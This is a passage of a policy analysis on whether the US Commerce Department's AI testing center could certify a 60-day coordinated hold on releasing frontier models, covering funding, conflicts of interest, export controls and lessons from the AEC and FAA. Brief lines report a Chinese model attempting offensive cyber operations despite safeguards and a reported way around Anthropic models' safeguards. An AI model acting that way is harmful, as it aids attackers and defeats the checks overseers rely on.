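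The government chose chemistry, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that officials should interpret the results and make the decisions. That division of labor is sensible, but the benchmark took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership, or about five doublings on METR's measure of AI progress. Scale also has a commercial interest in the government needing more tests, and Fenkell offered to build them "over and over again" in other fields. Some of Scale's private customers may be developers whose models it scores. A certifier that used Scale's tests would need to know who those customers were.

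Besides Scale, NIST lists research and data agreements with METR, the RAND Corporation, Carnegie Mellon University and others, and it has a consortium of more than 290 organizations. The center chairs a task force through which it can draw on the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and several departments for national security tests. The center also still works with the British institute. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quotes their joint finding from July that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

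NIST routinely relies on partners and could not have run the AES contest without outside cryptographers. But anyone could attack an AES entry and publish the result, whereas developers decide who gets access to an unreleased model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This overlooks the center's work, though the center also depends on the companies for access.

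### Staff and money

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a maximum, since Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000". Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, because the center also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

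ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's annual funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. The two ratios are consistent if the British institute gets between $80 million and $90 million and only Transformer counts the loan. The center does not appear to publish a headcount, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. People in Washington rate the center's staff highly. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

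The center's budget is about 100 times what Commerce says it spends on export certificates, but testing frontier models costs far more than reviewing certificate applications. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million. That figure reflects the extra work people expect the center to take on. Antitrust review would probably add to the cost.

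Even with more money for recruitment, the center could face conflicts of interest among its staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts the center needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested hiring them for "tours of duty". People who had recently worked at a developer would understand its models well, but some would probably expect to return and might find it awkward to refuse that developer's exemption application.

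### What the center could check in the 60-day agreement

The three developers would ask the certifier to accept several separate factual claims. The center's experience suggests it could check some of them well and others hardly at all.

| Fact | Could the center check it? |
|---|---|
| The cyber score of a model it receives | Yes, if it has enough time and a nearly final version |
| Whether that score reflects real danger | Partly, with help from security agencies |
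| Whether new safeguards work on day 60 | Mostly, by trying to break them |
| How far behind foreign developers are | Roughly |
| Whether defenders need the full 60 days | Only in part |
| Whether a developer has a stronger model that it has not submitted | No |
| Whether a developer had planned to release its model during the hold | Not from testing |
| What subscribers would lose | No |
| Whether the companies' staff discuss release dates or prices | No |

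The center can already compare rival American models on the same cyber tests. For its report on GLM-5.2, it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with some of their safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Mythos Preview scored 66 percent.

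With these scores, the choice of test could determine which company has to hold back its model. If the 60-day agreement set its threshold at 50 percent on ExploitBench, Anthropic would have to hold back Mythos Preview while OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5. A threshold of 70 percent on the puzzles would hold back GPT-5.5 instead, although the gap between the two models' puzzle scores is small enough to be chance. The center could tell the certifier which test better predicts real attacks. It would also have to take into account that each company has a commercial reason to prefer the test that would restrict only its rival.

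The center's estimates of how far foreign models trail American ones would also be useful. It judged DeepSeek V4 to be eight months behind, and matched GLM-5.2 to an American model released about six months earlier. In cyber skills alone, it matched GLM-5.2 to a model only about four months older. A two-month hold could therefore give up between a quarter and a half of the American lead, depending on which gap matters.

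It is harder to determine whether defenders need 60 days. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day because it controlled the product. But a model that finds weaknesses in other people's software creates work for thousands of organizations, and testing the model does not show how fast a power company, for example, installs updates. The government's cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the center's task force, might have that information.

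The center cannot know about a model that a developer keeps to itself. A public sale during the hold would be obvious, but private access for a few favored customers might not be. A developer could also submit a weaker version that falls below the mark and release a stronger one later. Testing again after release would catch this, but the model would already be on sale.

The center has some information relevant to competition but no practice in using it. It compares what models cost to run, and it gets private data on how AI is spreading through the economy through its research agreements. An economist could use both to estimate what subscribers would lose from a safety agreement. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the center's duties, doesn't mention protecting customers or smaller developers. The testing agreements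 never required the center to ask whether a developer was postponing a launch for safety or because its product wasn't ready.

Developers send the center models shortly before release, so its staff learn something about launch dates. This makes it risky to coordinate a delay through the center. Staff might know, for example, that Google is three weeks from a launch and OpenAI is three months away, and a careless remark in a joint meeting could reveal one company's plans to the other. If Commerce became the certifier, it would need strict rules about what its testers could tell applicants and the department's own reviewers.

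The center's dependence on developers' goodwill may be the biggest problem. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the center. If it recommended that Commerce refuse the 60-day agreement, the three developers could stop giving it models, and it would lose much of its ability to do its main job. Its staff would know this when they wrote the recommendation. Industry support for the center might also weaken if it gained the power to say no. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May 2026 agreements and praised the center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

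Developers would also lose free security testing and some credibility with customers if they left the agreements. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. The center would have more bargaining power if developers wanted an exemption from the government. A new law could require them to provide access to their models and launch records when they apply and for as long as the certificate lasts.

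This would not help with a fourth developer that never applied. If that developer objected that the shared test was unfair to its model, the center could investigate only if the developer volunteered the model for testing. The developer might not want to give its most valuable secret to the agency that had just approved its rivals' agreement.

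## Commerce's duty to promote American AI and who directs the center

Any certifier inside Commerce would work for a secretary who must also help American AI companies win customers abroad. The AI center's own mission contains a dual mandate, meaning that it must both promote the industry and judge it. Other parts of the department have financial ties to AI developers and their suppliers or handle export policy that affects them. It is unclear how much control the secretary still has over the center, because White House officials took over some decisions about its leadership and publications in 2026.

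### Three names in three years

Commerce created the center in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, though the center kept its job of looking for vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST and work regularly with other Commerce bureaus. Those bureaus include the ones that promote exports and the one that restricts them.

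The center's third name came from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order covered the whole government, so the new name is weak evidence that the center's work changed. The 2025 renaming is better evidence because Lutnick also changed the center's mission.

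NIST now describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The center is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also represents the United States abroad, where it is meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

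A private agreement among developers is not foreign regulation, so this last duty would not apply to it directly. But by certifying the 60-day agreement, the US government would officially accept that some models are dangerous enough to keep off the market for 60 days. European regulators could cite that finding to demand their own delay, and the center's staff, who are supposed to argue against such demands, would have supplied the evidence for them. The duty could also make the center too willing to certify agreements. If foreign governments complained that nobody was restraining American developers, the center could point to a certified safety agreement, even a weak one.

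The phrase "demonstrable risks" may also matter. The 60-day agreement fits it well, since the center can show that a model breaks into computer systems. Developers who wanted to delay a model because it might someday escape their control would find that risk harder to demonstrate.

Transformer points out that Congress has not written the center's current responsibilities into law, which is why Lutnick could change them with an announcement. A law that relied on the center's tests would have to define the center's purpose, or a later secretary could change that too.

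### The export program and the chip money

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies heavily on Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the department. These recommendations include finding security risks in AI models and promoting AI exports.

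On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce secretary consults other departments and picks the packages that will get diplomatic support and help with federal financing. The International Trade Administration, whose export office also reviews applications under the 1982 Act, launched the program in October 2025.

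Suppose one of the three developers in the 60-day agreement has promised its next model to a foreign government as part of such a package, and delivery is due during a hold. The officials who arranged the sale would have a reason to want the certificate refused or the hold shortened. They might also prefer not to learn that the model was dangerous.

Commerce also has a financial interest in companies that supply AI developers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave it $39 billion for grants to semiconductor manufacturers. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to convert about $8.9 billion in unpaid grants and other money promised to Intel into roughly 10 percent of the company's shares. The government promised not to take a board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which limits its influence over the company, but it still gains when the share price rises. The deal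 covered about 433 million shares, so a one-dollar change in the price changes the value of the full stake by about $433 million, or about 43 times the AI center's annual funding from Congress.

A coordinated delay would probably make little difference to Intel. The conflict of interest would be greater if developers agreed on common safeguards, such as running their most capable models only on processors with a certain security feature. If Intel's processors had the feature and a competitor's did not, Commerce would be judging an agreement that could raise the value of the government's shares in Intel.

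The government has also taken a share of chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, which design AI processors, agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The next month the administration arranged to collect this share as a tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers.

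The money goes to the Treasury, so it does not pay anyone's salary at Commerce, but it would complicate any decision Commerce might face as certifier about a 60-day hold. The center estimates that the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind American ones, and the hold would use up some of that lead. Commerce could try to protect the lead by approving fewer chip sales to China during the hold, an option that few other agencies would have. But the government would lose $250 million for each billion dollars of sales Commerce blocked, a loss Commerce could avoid by refusing the hold.

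The chip deals also set a bad precedent for granting government favors. Federal law forbids Commerce from charging a fee to consider an export license application, and critics argued that the 15 percent arrangement amounted to such a fee. A law on AI safety agreements should bar the certifier from taking payments, shares or a cut of revenue from the companies that apply.

### Eighteen days without Fable

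The department's strongest power over developers is export control, which belongs to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 12 June 2026 Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

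The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the controls. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a license because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by letter, without writing a general rule.

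Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led the software industry to believe that remote access to a program was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the authority to treat it as one. Within weeks, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the control on Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which he explained the decision by citing the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with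 American interests. Experts can assess diversion risks, but alignment with American interests could mean almost anything, so a developer whose application failed on that ground would have little basis for an appeal.

In return for the lifting of restrictions on its models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

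This episode is the best evidence that Commerce will sometimes hold back American AI, despite its duty to promote it. The department took two of the country's most capable models off the market and accepted the commercial damage.

It also gives Commerce more bargaining power than the AI center has alone. A developer can leave a testing agreement, but it would hesitate to antagonize a department that can shut down its product by sending a letter. This bargaining power would help a certifier get access to models and records. It would also make it harder for applicants to refuse conditions that had little to do with safety or competition, or to challenge a rejection in court.

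Finally, the control began with a complaint from another company. Mayer Brown mentions public reports that an unnamed American company told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon builds its own models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to guess, and the warning may have been justified. A certifier would receive many such warnings from rivals. Under the 1982 Act, Commerce publishes a notice and takes comments before it decides, whereas Anthropic's customers learned about the June letter when the models stopped working.

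### Which office held which power

By the summer of 2026 several offices could affect when an American developer released a model, and only some of them belonged to Commerce.

| Power | Office |
|---|---|
| Testing models by voluntary agreement | The AI center, in NIST |
| Promoting AI exports and reviewing export certificates | The International Trade Administration, in Commerce |
| Licensing exports of chips and, in June 2026, access to models | BIS, in Commerce; the secretary signed the letter to Anthropic |
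| Chip grants and the Intel shares | The Commerce secretary, with an investment office created in 2025 |
| Secret cyber benchmarks, and the threshold for covered models | The Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency |
| Stopping the center's public reports | White House officials, including the National Cyber Director |

The June executive order on AI left Commerce out of the group that designs the secret benchmarks, as a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026) shows. It also let the director of the NSA decide when to share results with developers. A certifier in Commerce that wanted to use those results to judge the 60-day agreement might need another agency's permission to show them to the applicants.

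### Who runs the center

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the center. Slashdot (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials worried about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. One source said some senior White House figures had not known about the choice in advance. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

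The reported objection to Burns concerned one company that was out of favor. It doesn't look like a general rule against hiring directors from the industry, since the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI. Such a rule would be defensible, though it would exclude many of the best candidates. If Anthropic applied for a certificate with two rivals, it would have reason to wonder whether the same officials would treat its application fairly, and so would a fourth developer on bad terms with the White House.

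Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But the April statement that Mitchell quotes called Fall the center's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Citing public reports, Representative Ro Khanna later asked Commerce to justify what he called the White House's abrupt removal of both men. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, found no further explanation for Fall's departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center, which still had no permanent head in November.

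While the center was changing directors, other officials were competing for its work. In May 2026, according to Lawfare, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, proposed a new center for evaluating AI models under the Director of National Intelligence. The Lawfare article described the idea as sensible because the intelligence agencies know a lot about AI and cyberattacks, but it also noted that the AI center had a head start. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight among Commerce, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides friendly to the industry.

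In June administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, names Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause was supposed to last while the administration carried out the new executive order. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success", which doesn't explain why the center had to stop publishing its results.

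The center published at least one assessment during the pause, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, so the assessment must have come later. One assessment is not enough to show that officials allowed only findings about foreign models to be published, and Khanna complained that the center was also withholding work on how Chinese models manipulate content. Budd, a Republican, wanted publication to resume partly because the center's reports had shown the weaknesses of Chinese models. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and only copied Lutnick, evidently because he thought the White House made the decisions.

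On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Lutnick agreed to share control in about the same month that Burns lost his job. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer because of coordination problems with Commerce.

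The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story that ABC News carried. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would change or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

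These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have lost an internal dispute. But the accounts agree on the direction of change, and the White House has not denied it.

Informal control would be a particular problem for a certifier. In *Horizons v. Baldrige*, the appeals court reviewed the record Commerce had when it issued the certificate. If a White House aide called the center and asked it to soften a finding about the 60-day agreement, the call would probably not be in the record, and a fourth developer challenging the certificate might never hear of it. Requiring the Attorney General's concurrence wouldn't solve this, because the Attorney General works for the same president. A law could at least require the certifier to log every contact from outside its staff about an application, including those from the White House, and publish the log with its decision.

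Applicants would also have several officials to appeal to. Axios reported in June that Bessent and Cairncross were clashing over AI policy, and that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Huston replied that the two were working closely together. In October Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the additional role of AI czar. A company that expected Commerce to refuse its application could look for a friendlier official elsewhere, and Amazon's approach to Bessent shows that companies already know how to do this. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

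Moving the decision from Commerce to the White House would not remove the pressure to promote American AI. In August, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become a top choice around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

### Too strict or too lenient

The usual worry about a dual mandate is that the agency will be lenient with the industry. It is less clear what leniency would mean for safety agreements, because the companies are asking for permission to slow down.

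The simplest fear is that Commerce would refuse a sound agreement. Suppose the cyber score in the 60-day agreement is a good measure, and defenders would use the time to repair their software. Hospitals and power companies might avoid attacks, but nobody could say afterward which attacks the hold had prevented. Late deliveries to foreign customers and headlines about a shrinking lead over China would be visible at once. An official whose job is to expand exports would give those problems much more weight than the prevented attacks.

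The events of June complicate this prediction because they show that the administration would accept delays it controlled. It kept Fable off the market for 18 days, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and then wrote a framework for reviewing models for up to 30 days before release. But it dismissed the developers' request for permission to arrange a slowdown themselves as "moat-digging". The bias might therefore be against delays that companies design. If so, applicants would do better to let the government decide what triggers a delay and how long it lasts.

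Commerce might also approve a harmful agreement because it seemed to strengthen American companies against China. For example, the three developers might agree to share a list of customers they suspect of distillation and to refuse service to everyone on it. The list would help against Chinese laboratories that copy American models, but it might also include an American startup that uses the three companies' models to help build a cheaper competitor. The startup would lose access to all three at once, and its customers would lose a cheaper option. A department with a mission to secure American dominance could easily focus mostly on the foreign threat.

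The same reasoning could excuse higher prices. Training frontier models is very expensive, and the three developers might argue that slightly less domestic competition would let them invest more and stay ahead. Antitrust lawyers would recognize this as an old argument for national champions, large domestic companies that a government protects to help them beat foreign ones. Export officials might find the argument more persuasive than antitrust lawyers would.

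Commerce could make both mistakes and still have an approval rate that looks balanced. Suppose it received applications for five sound agreements to delay and five harmful agreements, then refused all the sound ones and approved all the harmful ones. Its approval rate would be 50 percent, but every decision would be wrong. To detect this, Congress would need to know what kind of agreement each application involved and why Commerce decided as it did.

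The case for either bias rests so far on motive and opportunity, because Commerce has never ruled on an AI safety agreement. Its staff might resist the pressure, as the center's scientists seem to have done when they wrote careful reports, even though the press releases about them were triumphant.

### What Commerce would bring

The case for giving Commerce the job is still serious, because the department already knows a great deal about the industry. Its export controllers study chips and who buys them, its trade officials know what foreign customers want, and the center's staff have tested models from five leading developers. An agency with no stake in AI would avoid the conflicts, but it might take years to learn what these people know, and in the meantime it would depend on what the applicants told it.

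Companies also share information with Commerce that they might keep from an enforcement agency. A developer that gives the center a model with its safeguards removed shows the government how dangerous its product can be, and it may do so partly because the center cannot fine it. Budd's letter calls NIST's experts a trusted resource for AI companies. The June letter to Anthropic may already have reduced Commerce's advantage in getting this information.

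The Federation of American Scientists also argues that promoting American AI depends on trust. People and businesses will be slow to adopt AI that behaves unpredictably, and the United States can't credibly lead on international standards without reliable ways to test models. On this view, an agency that promotes AI should want strict tests, much as a meat exporter wants honest inspectors. A major cyberattack using an American model could harm AI exports more than a 60-day hold would.

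The argument is right about the industry's long-term interest, but it is a less reliable guide to what officials will do, because a secretary would see lost sales immediately and may leave office before the benefits arrive. Foreign buyers also care whether they can depend on the supplier. After the June shutdown, Sobhan reports, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. That experience could make Commerce more reluctant to support the next delay, even a well-founded one. It could also make a certified agreement more attractive, since customers would know the conditions and maximum length of a hold in advance.

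The same organization wants Commerce to sponsor a national AI laboratory, run by an outside organization under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. This is meant to keep the department's expertise while giving the scientists more distance from politics. The laboratory could also pay more than the government does. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers often earn five times the cap or more. A small laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example of a larger one is a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

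Such a laboratory would be harder to redirect informally, because its director and scientists would not be federal employees. But Commerce would still set its goals and fund it, and the proposal lists support for export promotion among the laboratory's tasks. The laboratory would also need about 18 months to start.

Even the argument from trust covers only part of a certifier's work. It gives Commerce a reason to care whether a model is safe, because an unsafe one could frighten customers away, but much less reason to protect subscribers from three developers who use a real danger as an excuse for a longer delay than they need. Foreign buyers would probably not notice the extra weeks, and the companies that Commerce is supposed to promote would profit from them.

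## What happened to other agencies told both to promote and to judge

Several older federal agencies spent decades both promoting an industry and judging it, and investigators studied their failures in detail. In most of these cases, Congress or a cabinet secretary later separated the two duties. Comparing an agency before and after the split gives a rough test of whether combining the duties caused the failures.

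### Why effort drifts to the better-rewarded task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes people work harder, but it also leads them to neglect the other tasks. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. The teachers spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, which are harder to measure.

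A small worked example applies this to a dual mandate. Suppose an official divides effort between promoting an industry (p) and judging it (j). The personal cost of the work depends only on the total:

cost = ½(p + j)²

The official's superiors notice promotion more, because an export contract has a dollar value and a careful review usually doesn't. The official's reward, in praise, budget or career prospects, is

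reward = 3p + j

A unit of judging is as tiring as a unit of promotion but earns a third as much, so the official puts everything into promotion. With j = 0, the official's net gain is 3p − ½p², which reaches its maximum of 4.5 at p = 3. Beyond that point, extra effort adds more fatigue than reward. Moving one of the three units to judging would cut the gain to 2.5.

This official would neglect judging even without a bribe or any dislike of the task. But complete neglect depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the two tasks draw on the same energy. If each task imposed a separate burden, ½p² + ½j², the official would choose p = 3 and j = 1, favoring promotion but still doing some judging. Another is that each unit of effort on a given task always earns the same reward. Under these assumptions, if superiors raised the reward for judging from 1 to 4, the official would abandon promotion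 altogether, a larger shift than real agencies usually make.

The example also leaves out professional pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so an employer who pays a flat wage can tell the worker how to divide that work among tasks. They prove that a flat wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential. For a certifier, this is an argument against judging staff by export sales or by the number of applications they approve.

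Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that an employer who can divide work between two people give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies their theory to federal agencies and predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants and no company has captured it, because Congress can't see how well the agency is doing on the harder-to-measure goal. Biber's main example is the Forest Service. Many observers thought it favored timber, which is easy to count, over wildlife.

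Biber also concedes that Congress sometimes wants an agency to neglect one of its goals. Members asked the Forest Service for more timber, and it supplied more. Similarly, if a Commerce secretary refused every coordinated delay because the president wanted American AI to move fast, the problem would be the president's instructions more than the department's structure.

### A comparison of 144 agencies

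In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested whether agencies that regulate and also do something else perform worse. The performance data came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which George W. Bush's budget office used to grade nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of the grade that measured whether programs achieved their goals and combined the scores of 1,062 programs into averages for 144 agencies. A staff survey showed how many employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

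| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff clear about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored nine points lower than the other two groups combined, a gap that chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. When Carrigan allowed for funding and political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points, or a fifth of the average mixed agency's score. The gap was the same size among agencies within the same department.

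The mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on their other programs. If officials had been sacrificing regulation to promotion, as in the worked example, the regulatory programs should have scored lower. Carrigan suspected that employees were confused about priorities. The survey partly supported this, but differences in clarity about priorities accounted for only about 14 percent of the gap between mixed agencies and others.

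A later study by Carrigan, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs also did worse. The main reason seemed to be that they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people. A certifier in Commerce would be in this position, because the department would judge applications from OpenAI and Google while also helping them export.

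These findings are useful but limited. The budget office gave higher grades to agencies with more conservative reputations, so Carrigan had to adjust for political leaning. The "other programs" category includes research and grants as well as promotion. The data compare different agencies rather than the same agency before and after a breakup, and Congress may give mixed duties to agencies whose work is already harder. Carrigan does not conclude that every mixed agency should be split. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a mathematical model in which combining conflicting missions can be better than separating them if the underlying tasks need close coordination.

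### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulators under a director who reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the manager responsible for development. But the commissioners still supervised both regulation and development.

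The AEC's reputation suffered badly at hearings in 1972 and 1973 about emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, had given priority to the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, over safety research that the regulators wanted for ordinary plants. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, since a new reactor is easier to recognize as an achievement than safety research, whose best outcome is usually the absence of an accident.

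The AEC's regulators were also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970 their staff grew by about 50 percent and their caseload by about 600 percent. An agency with no duty to promote nuclear power would have struggled with that too, so the dual mandate was probably only one of the causes of the AEC's failure.

In 1974 Congress split the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act. Biber explains that Congress was responding to claims that the conflict made the AEC a poor safety regulator. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and what became the Department of Energy took over research and development.

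The NRC opened in January 1975 with many of the AEC's regulators. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The AEC had approved its construction and the NRC had licensed it to operate. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, saw signs that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. It also found a failure that had little to do with promotion. In 1977 the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake without serious harm. Nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from the incident.

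The NRC became much stricter after the accident, and the nuclear industry came to blame it for slow and expensive licensing. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Separating regulation from promotion therefore seems to have eventually changed the regulator's priorities, but an agency that only judges safety has little reason to care about the delay and expense its caution causes. A certifier with only that job might approve a 60-day hold when 20 days would be enough.

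### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated, under a 1958 law. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to make safety the agency's only priority, and that October Congress passed a law under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate".

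The law made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce but, despite its heading, did not remove promotion entirely. Under the federal code of 2000, which Biber quotes, the FAA's administrator still had to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they didn't mean to require any change in the FAA's organization or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

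It is hard to say how much the dual mandate contributed to the ValuJet crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated it, blamed a maintenance contractor for improperly packing oxygen generators and the airline for failing to supervise the contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold that carried the generators. The board had asked for such equipment after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost. A duty to promote airlines could have pushed the FAA toward that decision. But presidents of both parties had told agencies to weigh the costs of new rules, so a regulator with no promotional duty might have made the same decision. The FAA adopted the requirement in 1998.

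The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States then fell by 83 percent in about a decade, according to a joint team of government and industry experts formed in the late 1990s. The 1996 law can explain little of this drop, since it left the FAA's work unchanged and the team succeeded by working more closely with the airlines.

The FAA's worst failure since then was its certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, after software that many pilots knew little about pushed the planes' noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. In 2020, investigators for a House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts.

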